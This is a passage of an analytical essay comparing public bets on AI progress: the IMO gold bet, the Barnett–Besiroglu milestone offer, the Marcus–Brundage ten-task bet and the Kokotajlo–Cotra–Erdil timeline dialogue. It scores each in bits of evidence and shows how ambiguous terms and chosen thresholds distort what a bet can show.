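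By this time traders were betting on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market that would resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. They discovered that the two men's forecasts had different deadlines. Yudkowsky had originally written about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which somebody might show by running a new model on old problems it hadn't trained on. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the Olympiad it attempted.

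The difference mattered once language models began improving quickly at mathematics. On Manifold, one trader argued that if OpenAI's o3-mini got a gold score on the 2024 problems, and OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them, the bet would be settled at least in spirit. Another replied that a model built after the 2024 contest plainly failed the condition. Christiano said he would now judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

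He later estimated that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the wording had let companies keep attempting the 2025 paper until the end of the year, and much more if it had let them attempt any past paper at any time. With forecasts of 10% and 16%, a gold would have given Yudkowsky 0.68 bits instead of 1, so an ambiguity about a few months could have reduced his score by a third.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems for a gold. Partial credit wouldn't count, and a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The market stood at 45%, down from about 85% earlier in the year.

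### Five problems out of six

OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-level score that July. Both systems fully solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), an experimental general-purpose language model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded each proof. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs. Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved to yes.

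Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) argues that the result wasn't entirely clear-cut, since Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was also the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics. If Yudkowsky had also given 16% to that question, the failure alone would have been about 0.19 bits of evidence in Christiano's favor. Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as a gold with it, but somewhat less.

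However, he had been wrong about how an AI would reach gold. His main worry had been that a traditional automated theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low gold threshold, probably 28 points or fewer. Instead, the gold-level scores came from language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, in a year when contestants needed five full solutions for gold.

The contest was also unusually favorable to AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Five of the six were rated 25 or less on a scale where the hardest problems are rated 50, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50. The five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved, so the contest had almost no chance of revealing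 a new ability between those levels. Epoch does credit the models with reliability, since each had a single submission and wrote five proofs without logical gaps.

An easy exam paper doesn't reduce Yudkowsky's one bit, because both men knew that papers vary and Christiano's 8% explicitly allowed for a lucky year. The paper's difficulty does matter to anyone using the gold as evidence about timelines, who can also consider how it was won. A gold that depended on an easy paper is weaker evidence of fast progress than an average gold, while one from a general-purpose model may be stronger. Mowshowitz thought the method was the big news, not the medal by itself. Sceptical readers of OpenAI's announcement doubted that the method would work on tasks where success is harder to check than in a proof.

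Much of the surprise also came before the result. Mowshowitz quotes a record showing that the median forecast for the first AI gold moved from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022, and to 2026 by July 2024. Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Someone who had followed this should already have made part of the update Christiano announced in 2022, and shouldn't repeat that part because of the medal.

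### Should one bet double a forecaster's weight?

In the first version of his 2022 post, Christiano said that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if no gold came. A commenter objected that these updates were far too strong because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have used factors of more like 1.05 and 1.005, and would have updated more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025.

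Christiano's numbers come from a standard method of combining expert forecasts. The reader gives each expert a weight, then multiplies it by the probability that expert gave to what happened. Equal weights become 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, after a gold, and 84 to 92, or about 1 to 1.1, otherwise.

The same thing happens if the experts bet their credibility against each other. Suppose each starts with 1,000 units and the average of their forecasts, 12%, sets the odds. Christiano stakes 333 units against Yudkowsky's 45. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667. If none does, Christiano ends with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955. A commenter on Christiano's post worked through a version with slightly different odds and got nearly the same answer.

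The arithmetic is right, but it only compares two probabilities for an Olympiad gold, and readers mostly want to know whose understanding of AI to trust. Another commenter said that the bet compared a few hours of Yudkowsky's thinking with a few hours of Christiano's, and was imperfect evidence about the models behind that thinking. The result might also overlap with what readers already knew about the two men, in which case counting it in full would count some evidence twice.

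Christiano mostly conceded. He said that neither of them had particularly careful views on the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much. He moved the claim about weights to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription, though he still endorsed the method in general.

Christiano's own change of mind is a good reason to side with the objector. He went from 4% to 8% in a week by reading old exam papers, and he later said that this had little to do with forecasting AI. If he had stayed at 4%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky two bits, and readers using the same method would have given Yudkowsky four times Christiano's weight, even though Christiano's beliefs about takeoff and investment would have been the same. For a reader who began with equal trust in the two men, a factor of 2 raises Yudkowsky's share to 67%, and the commenter's 1.05 raises it to 51%.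 The lower figure seems much closer to what a few hours' thought about school mathematics can show about who understands AI.

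## Bets on lists of tasks: Barnett and Besiroglu in 2022, Marcus and Brundage in 2024

Christiano had wanted more bets than the one on an Olympiad medal, and two pairs of forecasters have since bet on lists of AI achievements. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI progress, offered a bet on seven milestones to anybody with short timelines. Both had conceded by the end of 2023. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on ten tasks with a deadline at the end of 2027.

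Both pairs bet on whether AI would complete a certain number of the tasks on their list, rather than on each task separately. So each list produces a single yes or no, which depends heavily on the number they chose.

### Seven milestones and two takers

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) in response to a forum post. The post's author saw more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and wanted the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

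Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of the seven milestones happened by the deadline. Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1, staking three dollars for every dollar Barnett and Besiroglu staked. The last column of the table gives Barnett's opinion of each milestone, from his 2023 retrospective.

| Milestone | What counted | Barnett's later view |
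|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% doesn't show much competence |
| A very large training run for one model | Over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily get there in time |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
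| APPS, a set of coding problems | Over 80% of the hardest group, with one answer each | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| The Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A dishwashing robot | Washes and stacks dishes at near-human speed, with under 1% errors | Probably a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

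Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. To expect a profit, Helm-Burger had to be more than 75% confident that at least two milestones would happen by 2030.

A commenter thought these odds didn't contradict the post that had provoked the bet, because someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance, give two milestones by 2030 a 60% chance, and still sensibly turn the bet down. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or do mathematical word problems.

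The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, did not expect most of the list to come first. The post had imagined a future in which AI becomes extremely good at writing software while its grasp of the physical world barely improves. In that future, only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely to the author, though the two mathematics milestones were also plausible. If dangerous AI could arrive in that way, missing the robot and Tesla milestones would be weak evidence against short timelines.

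### Why Barnett expected to lose

Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. He also denied that taking the bet meant he had a short timeline, since he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy.

Barnett and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because they were fairly neutral between views of takeoff. Even someone who expected AI to have almost no economic effect before AGI would expect it to do well on tests first. This neutrality made the bet acceptable to more people, but it also meant that a forecaster with a long timeline could be about as confident that AI would reach the milestones as one with a short timeline.

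Barnett gave at least two milestones by 2030 more than a 50% chance, so their arrival would provide less than one bit of evidence for any short-timeline view, even one that was certain of them. If he gave them 60% and Helm-Burger gave them 90%, for example, their arrival would provide 0.58 bits of evidence for Helm-Burger's view, and a reader who had given that view a 25% chance would raise it to 33%. Their absence would provide two bits of evidence for Barnett's view, so on these figures the 2030 bet could provide much stronger evidence against short timelines than for them.

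Because the threshold was two, the outcome also depended on the second-easiest milestone. If AI passed MMLU and MATH, it didn't matter whether a robot could stack plates. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore needed to be right about the easiest milestones and about how closely the milestones were related. With seven milestones that each have a 30% chance, the chance of reaching at least two is 67% if the milestones are independent, but only 30% if they all depend on the same underlying progress and arrive together.

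A few months after the offer, a Google model greatly improved on the MATH record, and Barnett downloaded the problems and read them himself. He had relied on other people's descriptions of them as difficult, but found some so simple that the calculator website Wolfram Alpha could solve them. The previous record, 6.9%, came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a much weaker model than the best available. He now gave himself about a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which was exactly his break-even point. His median date for AGI moved by only a few years, because he had mainly learned that MATH was easy.

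Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In his retrospective, Barnett called the bet a really bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines. He was surprised that so few people had accepted it, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how poor the predictions were.

### What the concession changed

Barnett had changed his mind about timelines before he conceded the bet, and mostly for other reasons. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he wrote that using ChatGPT had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier than he had thought. He had also built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and had thought more about how AI might speed up its own development. He also thought he had underestimated how fast companies could increase their spending, and he now expected regulation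 to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

His new median for transformative AI was about 2047, with about 2035 as the most likely year. He defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or an event of similar importance.

One reader argued that the concession should have changed Barnett's view much more. The reader said the bet was meant to test whether dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029, and because it had failed to disprove that idea, Barnett should now lean towards believing it. But failing to disprove a forecast doesn't confirm it, and here the milestones provided less than one bit of evidence. Barnett answered that it depended on what people meant by AGI. Over the previous two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life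 had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version on its original terms, and a 2% chance for 2030. Barnett had commented there that they would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. The benchmark and mathematics milestones were later met, but the robot and Tesla milestones were still unmet when a commenter looked back at the list. This pattern fits the future described in the original post.

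Barnett's later forecasts separate benchmarks from economic effects even more clearly. *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) records his prediction that the scenario *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until about 2029. But he didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year to 2029, or the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half. A bet on those two figures would have tested his view much better than MMLU did, though it would have taken longer to settle.

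By 2025 Besiroglu had switched sides. He bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Taylor gives the odds as 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour. Litt has already conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026).

Their bet covered one task and specified a standard, a price and a deadline. Litt could also judge the papers himself, so they didn't have to argue about a threshold.

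### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), agreed on a harder list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both say that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general enough to count as AGI.

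They say four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The table groups the tasks by order of appearance.

| Task | What AI has to do | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Follow a new film without reading reviews, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
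| Novels | Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Short biographies | Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Video games | Learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Legal briefs | Write persuasive briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
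| Code | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines without bugs, from a description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert |
| Books | Write Pulitzer-quality fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Most proficient |
| Screenplays | Write Oscar-quality screenplays, with little or no human help | Most proficient |
| Science | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality discoveries, with little or no human help | Most proficient |
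| Proofs | Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient |

The tasks in the 2024 bet come from two lists that Marcus had already proposed. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. This also avoided the problems that dishes and driving had caused in the 2022 offer.

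Marcus and Brundage also set up the judging differently. Barnett and Besiroglu had written very precise rules, even naming the blog post that would determine how fast people load a dishwasher. These rules made the result easier to judge, but the benchmarks measured the wrong thing. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks closer to what they cared about and left the details to a panel of judges they would choose together. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They can allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

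The judges also have to decide what is technically feasible, even if nobody has done it. As a rough guide, a task should require no more than $1 million in computing power and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage could therefore get credit for an Oscar-quality screenplay that no company has tried to produce, if the judges thought a model could write one. This protects him from losing because nobody had a commercial reason to attempt a task, but it requires the judges to assess work that may not exist. Two readers with identical views of AI could reasonably give quite different probabilities that eight tasks will be judged feasible, because they expect different things of the judges.

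### What the odds say about each man

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even only if the chance that AI does eight of the tasks is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus expects to gain at any lower probability, so he could reasonably take the bet even if he thought AI would probably do eight of them.

The table shows Marcus's expected gain at four probabilities and how much evidence each outcome would provide if Brundage's probability were exactly 91%.

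| Marcus's probability of eight tasks | Marcus's expected gain | Bits for Brundage's view if AI does eight | Bits for Marcus's view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17,800 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | $9,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | $2,400 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 90% | $200 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If Marcus's probability were 10%, the bet would provide more than three bits of evidence whichever way it went, far more than the Olympiad bet. If it were 90%, the bet would provide almost none. Marcus has not given a probability, so we can't tell from his acceptance of the bet which row applies.

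Marcus and Brundage explained in a note that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and didn't indicate a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. They advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. This is good advice, because someone offered ten to one to bet against an event should accept whether he thinks the event is nearly impossible or fairly likely.

Even Brundage's 91% is only a rough guide to what he believes. Both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever won, and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. Neither man can save money by winning, although the break-even point is unchanged. They said they were betting to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, and someone with that aim might accept worse odds than someone betting for profit.

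Their other statements are more helpful. Taylor quotes Brundage as saying in 2025 that he expected, very roughly, something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. Brundage had also expected that in 2025 AI would become capable of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor graded that forecast as probably false.

In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* (2025), Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Since he agrees that an AI completing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, he presumably thinks that result is unlikely. In a 2025 lecture reported by the trade magazine R&D World, he said that society was making a trillion-dollar bet on AGI being close. These statements place him near the top of the table, but they don't give a number that could be scored.

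### The eighth task

Three of the ten tasks are the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items, so AI has to do at least one of them to reach eight.

This makes a 91% chance of winning very hard to reach. If the tasks are independent and Brundage gives each of the seven a 95% chance and each of the three prize items 50%, his chance of winning is about 74%. To get to 91%, he would need about 99% on each of the seven and 60% on each prize item. If the tasks depend on the same progress, he is more likely to get all seven, but the three prize items are also more likely to all fail together.

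A commenter on the announcement thought that the prize items went beyond AGI, because very few people can write a Pulitzer-winning book or make a Nobel-winning discovery. The objection has some merit, since an AI could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do and still write mediocre screenplays. Marcus could then win the bet even if Brundage had been roughly right about AGI.

Brundage will owe $20,000 if AI finishes exactly seven tasks, just as he would if it finished none, but finishing none would be much stronger evidence for the sceptical view. Suppose the fast view assigns a 91% chance to eight or more tasks, 8% to exactly seven and 1% to fewer, while the sceptical view assigns these outcomes 10%, 20% and 70%. Exactly seven would then provide 1.3 bits of evidence for the sceptical view, and fewer than seven would provide 6.1 bits. The bet combines these into a single outcome,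 which would provide 3.3 bits.

It would also matter which seven tasks AI had done. If it failed only at the three prize items, the sceptic could say that it still lacked originality, and Brundage could reply that it now did what most professionals do. If it wrote a brilliant novel but still invented legal cases, the sceptic would have a good argument that it was unreliable. Marcus and Brundage could have avoided much of this ambiguity by each giving a probability for every task, which would also have shown what Marcus believed.

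In 2022 Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet with a lower threshold, on whether AI would do at least three of five tasks (*mantic monday 61422*, 2022). Four of them, on novels, films, code and proofs, are also among the ten in his 2024 bet with Brundage. The fifth was working as a cook.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Forecasters on a related question gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030. Some of that difference comes from the extra two years, but much of it must come from the lower number of tasks required. Someone who saw only the 17% forecast could easily have missed how much progress forecasters expected.

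### The score so far

Marcus made an interim forecast the day after announcing the bet, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025). He predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if AI reliably solved none.

He was right. At the end of 2025, he said that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any. Taylor also graded the forecast as correct, but thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task. In September, traders in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* market had put the chance of an AI solving more than four at 28%.

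If we take 28% as the fast view's probability and 5% as Marcus's, his success provided about 0.4 bits of evidence for his view. The result was a weaker test of Brundage's view, because he could have expected most of the tasks to be solved in 2026 and 2027. Marcus had also asked for a single system that had solved the tasks, while the bet allows some tailoring and counts any task that is feasible at modest cost.

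Mathematics has advanced the most since then. Marcus and Brundage softened the proofs task after Litt questioned its original wording and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task. AI now has to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas, using results that are already in formal libraries or that need only limited extra reading. It must get all 20 right, so a system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would have only a 36% chance of passing. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 makes this task look well within reach, although the judges would still want to see it done on ordinary papers.

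The same proof could also matter for the Nobel item. It is certainly important enough to be considered if the judges count mathematics as science, but it relied on expert guidance, and the task allows little or no human involvement. OpenAI's October results needed much less help, but the judges would have to find one of them important enough. Brundage needs a discovery that meets both conditions, which is much easier to imagine after the progress of 2026 than when he made the bet.

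Creative writing looks further behind. In August 2026, *hurtling through 2026* judged that AI clearly couldn't yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure or visual novel as good as specific admired games. An original game with ten hours of good writing requires some of the same skills as a screenplay. If that gap remains, the bet could depend on whether the judges accept a mathematical or scientific discovery as the eighth task.

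The Metaculus odds of 17% predate all of this, so they are a poor guide to Brundage's chances now. To win, he still needs AI to complete almost every task on the list by the end of 2027.

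## Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil put numbers on one scenario, 2023

In 2021, before Kokotajlo compared forecasts with Cotra and Erdil, he used an online forum to ask anyone who thought AGI was at least 20 years away what the 2020s would look like. He suspected that such people expected plenty of exciting AI progress, but nothing very dangerous or transformative before 2030.

One respondent expected the next 10 or 20 years to resemble the rise of the internet. A fund of technology shares had gained 734% since 2004, against 294% for the S&P 500, but the overall economy had grown slowly. The respondent expected AI companies to disrupt the stock market and daily life in a similar way, but thought people would still go to work because labour is hard to automate. For example, software still couldn't reliably transcribe a conversation.

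Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He saw a 25% chance that tiny self-replicating machines would be taking large parts of the Earth apart by 2030, but he expected that, until it was too late to intervene, the world would look just as the respondent described. He didn't expect economic growth to speed up before that point either, so he was still looking for a prediction that somebody could test in time.

Another respondent, who expected transformative AI around 2050, also expected that within the decade there would be useful AI copy-editors and chatbots that were fun to talk to. Kokotajlo asked whether a billion people would chat with one every day for fun. The respondent guessed not, because few technologies have that many daily users. That doubt was about how popular chatbots would become and had little to do with when AGI would arrive.

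### Why their medians were 36 years apart

In the three-hour written dialogue that Habryka moderated in 2023, Kokotajlo tried again with Cotra and Erdil, whose forecasts he knew differed from his. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI able to take over remote jobs was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo began with the computing power needed to train AGI, which he estimated at a few factors of ten less than Cotra did. He had lost confidence in estimates that start from the human brain. He also doubted that skills with slow feedback need far more compute than skills with fast feedback. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months. Kokotajlo thought a developer could train a model on about 100 trillion short predictions, then on 100 million or fewer tasks that each last a million seconds (about 12 days).

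Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. She still expected AGI to need larger models and more tinkering than he did, and a small difference of this kind can change a forecast date considerably. In 2023, companies could still scale up quickly by buying more of the chips already available. Cotra expected a training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs by then. If it couldn't, further scaling would require new data centres and chip factories, and progress would slow. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to replace those jobs before that slowdown.

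They also disagreed about practical obstacles. Cotra had been surprised by how slowly companies turned language models into products, and said the products she had expected in 2021 had arrived in 2023. Kokotajlo admitted he had made the same mistake, but thought such delays added only a few years, because AI companies could use an AI engineer internally long before the rest of the economy did, and the AI could help fix its own flaws. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, guessed his team could work about ten times faster with a remote AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra thought a tenfold speed-up would come only after companies had spent some time reorganising their work around such systems.

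Erdil thought Kokotajlo had made too little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would correct for it by multiplying the time remaining, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend, so a projection of computing power, for example, needs no such correction. He said he had in effect already doubled the time in his shortest scenarios, since he could easily imagine AGI in 2025 and gave 2027 as his median.

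A third disagreement was over transfer, the ability to apply learned skills to unfamiliar tasks. Human brains, for example, evolved for life on the savannah but can also run companies. Cotra thought language models had nothing like this ability, and compared their skill at coding to a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon. But she thought developers could train a model directly to do AI research, so it might speed up the field without transferring well to anything else. Erdil expected poor transfer to hold AI back much more. He was struck that GPT-4 could write code but reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses properly, and worried that similar gaps would appear whenever companies tried to replace people with AI.

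Erdil also doubted the compute-based models that Cotra and Kokotajlo relied on, and gave an example of how easily he could miss something. He had once accepted an estimate of the computation performed by evolution as a safe upper limit for AGI, then noticed that it ignored a selection effect, since only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make the estimate. The correction turned out not to matter, but he hadn't known that in advance. Cotra answered that past forecasters who came close, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had done so by tracking computing power. As Erdil understood it, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. If it arrived in 2037, Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22.

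Erdil saw no other clear route to AGI if scaling failed, so he based his forecast for that case on the long waits typical of technologies that nobody has a plan for building. He gave a one in three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. Much of the difference between his forecast and the other two came from these very late dates, which imply hardly anything about what AI will do next year.

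### One bit is hard to argue about

Partway through, Cotra noticed that she and Kokotajlo disagreed only slightly. He gave about 50% to his own median scenario or something faster, and she gave it 25%. She called the difference "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them saw and the other didn't. She said it is easy to find one bit somewhere, but hard to argue about whether it really is one bit.

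Cotra was comparing the two probabilities directly. If the scenario came true, Kokotajlo would have given it twice the probability she had, which is one bit of evidence in his favour. An argument that moved her from 25% to 50% beforehand would have to be slightly stronger, since it must triple her odds from 1:3 to 1:1, which takes 1.6 bits. That is still so little that she could have found all of Kokotajlo's arguments reasonable and kept her estimate. She described their disagreement as quantitative, because they agreed about nearly everything else.

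Cotra also thought the question itself favoured her. If someone asks whether AGI will take four years or longer, nearly any doubt is a reason to answer "longer". Asked why the same wasn't true of 20 years, she said there were many more examples of big, difficult changes to society taking 20 years than taking four.

### Six stages towards AGI

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in which superintelligent AGI arrives in the third quarter of 2026. For each stage, he asked the others for their credence, or degree of belief, that AGI would arrive by 2027, supposing that everything up to that point had happened.

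| Stage | Date in the scenario | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Late 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A lab releases a better model than GPT-4, which can read a screen and use a keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | The lab trains it as an agent that works in the background on documents and code | 65% | 37% | 12% |
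| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Mid-2025 | The model keeps learning from its users' tasks, millions treat it as a co-worker, and lab researchers are said to be about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next model does basically all of its own lab's AI research while people watch | 95% | 87% | 95% |
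| 6 | Mid-2026 | Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The steps are easier to compare as odds than as percentages, because going from 6% to 12% is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 56%. Erdil's 30% at stage 4 is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, and his 95% at stage 5 is odds of 19 to 1. Stage 5 would therefore multiply his odds by 44 (19 divided by 0.43).

| Step | Kokotajlo's odds | Cotra's odds | Erdil's odds |
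|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | × 1.0 | × 1.6 | × 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | × 2.1 |
| 2 to 3 | × 1.3 | × 1.7 | × 1.3 |
| 3 to 4 | × 3.9 | × 3.0 | × 2.4 |
| 4 to 5 | × 2.1 | × 2.2 | × 44 |
| All of 0 to 4 | × 9 | × 12 | × 6.7 |

Each multiplier is that person's own likelihood ratio. Erdil implied that, once stage 4 had happened, stage 5 was 44 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2027 as if it wasn't. Cotra put the same ratio at 2.2. She said her updates were spread evenly because the whole story seemed plausible to her, and she was mainly unsure how much extra scale and practical work each stage would take.

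The first four stages would have made all three more confident in AGI by 2027, but would not have brought Kokotajlo and Erdil closer to agreement. Kokotajlo's odds started out 16 times as high as Erdil's and would have been 21 times as high after two years of spectacular progress. The two agree only at stage 5.

To judge which forecaster to trust, a reader needs the probability each gave to reaching a given stage, which nobody asked for. The table does put upper limits on these probabilities. A forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, so their credence today has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. Erdil's credence was 6% and would rise to 30% at stage 4, so he could have given at most a 20% chance of reaching that stage. The limit is 27% for Cotra and 56% for Kokotajlo. If Erdil and Kokotajlo were both at their limits, reaching stage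 4 would provide about 1.5 bits of evidence in Kokotajlo's favour. For stage 5, Erdil's limit is 6% and Kokotajlo's is 53%, and the evidence would be about 3.1 bits.

### What Erdil meant by 95%

Erdil's jump at stage 5 surprised the others. Someone who had expected AGI to take decades might think that AI researchers, even fast ones, would need another ten years to reach it. Erdil explained that he had relied on the scenario's statement that the model was "basically doing all the work by itself". He took this to mean all the work of running an AI lab, and found it hard to imagine an AI that could do that and wasn't already AGI.

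Cotra had read the same stage differently. She thought the AIs were doing the technical research while people managed them, and she saw no reason to assume that a system that could do research on its own could do everything else. Erdil said that on this reading he would be far below 95%. His estimate might rise only a little from stage 4, or not at all, because he didn't expect to see an AI that automated research but couldn't take over the lab's other tasks.

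The largest number in the table depends on an ambiguous sentence. On one reading, stage 5 multiplies Erdil's odds by 44, but AGI has more or less arrived by then, so the observation comes too late to be useful. On the other reading, the observation comes earlier and the multiplier might be close to 1. We can't tell from the 44 whether the automation of research is a good signal in general.

### Energy, loans and a philosopher's experiments

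The three had also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177. Steady growth towards Kokotajlo's date would mean a 32-fold rise by 2027, so one reader offered to bet him €10,000 at even odds that energy use wouldn't rise that much.

Kokotajlo replied that he expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years, rather than steady growth. His median for energy use in 2027 was the same as the reader's, so they had nothing to bet on for that year, even though Kokotajlo expected a thousandfold rise by about 2031.

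The reader then proposed betting on whether superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo said that money would be worth much less to him after AGI, so a bet that paid him then would be no use. If he wanted cash now, he could take out an ordinary loan, which he didn't expect to have to repay. The reader did the sums and agreed that a loan was the better deal. Kokotajlo had already made about $1,000 of similar bets, but only to show that he was serious.

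Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better question over dinner, which Kokotajlo described in a comment on the dialogue Habryka published. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, has ideas for machine-learning experiments but needs engineers to build and run them. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace those engineers within four years, while he went on designing the experiments and interpreting the results. Erdil, who confirmed Kokotajlo's summary, thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

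They gave no exact probabilities. If Kokotajlo's was 60% and Erdil's was 15%, success would provide two bits of evidence for Kokotajlo and failure about 1.1 bits for Erdil, far more than the expected evidence from the Olympiad bet. The event would also come before AGI and take almost no effort to check. Only Kokotajlo could say whether the assistants had handled "most" of his ideas, but this mattered less because the two men were betting opinions rather than money. Coding agents have improved so much since then that Kokotajlo looks likely to be proved right.

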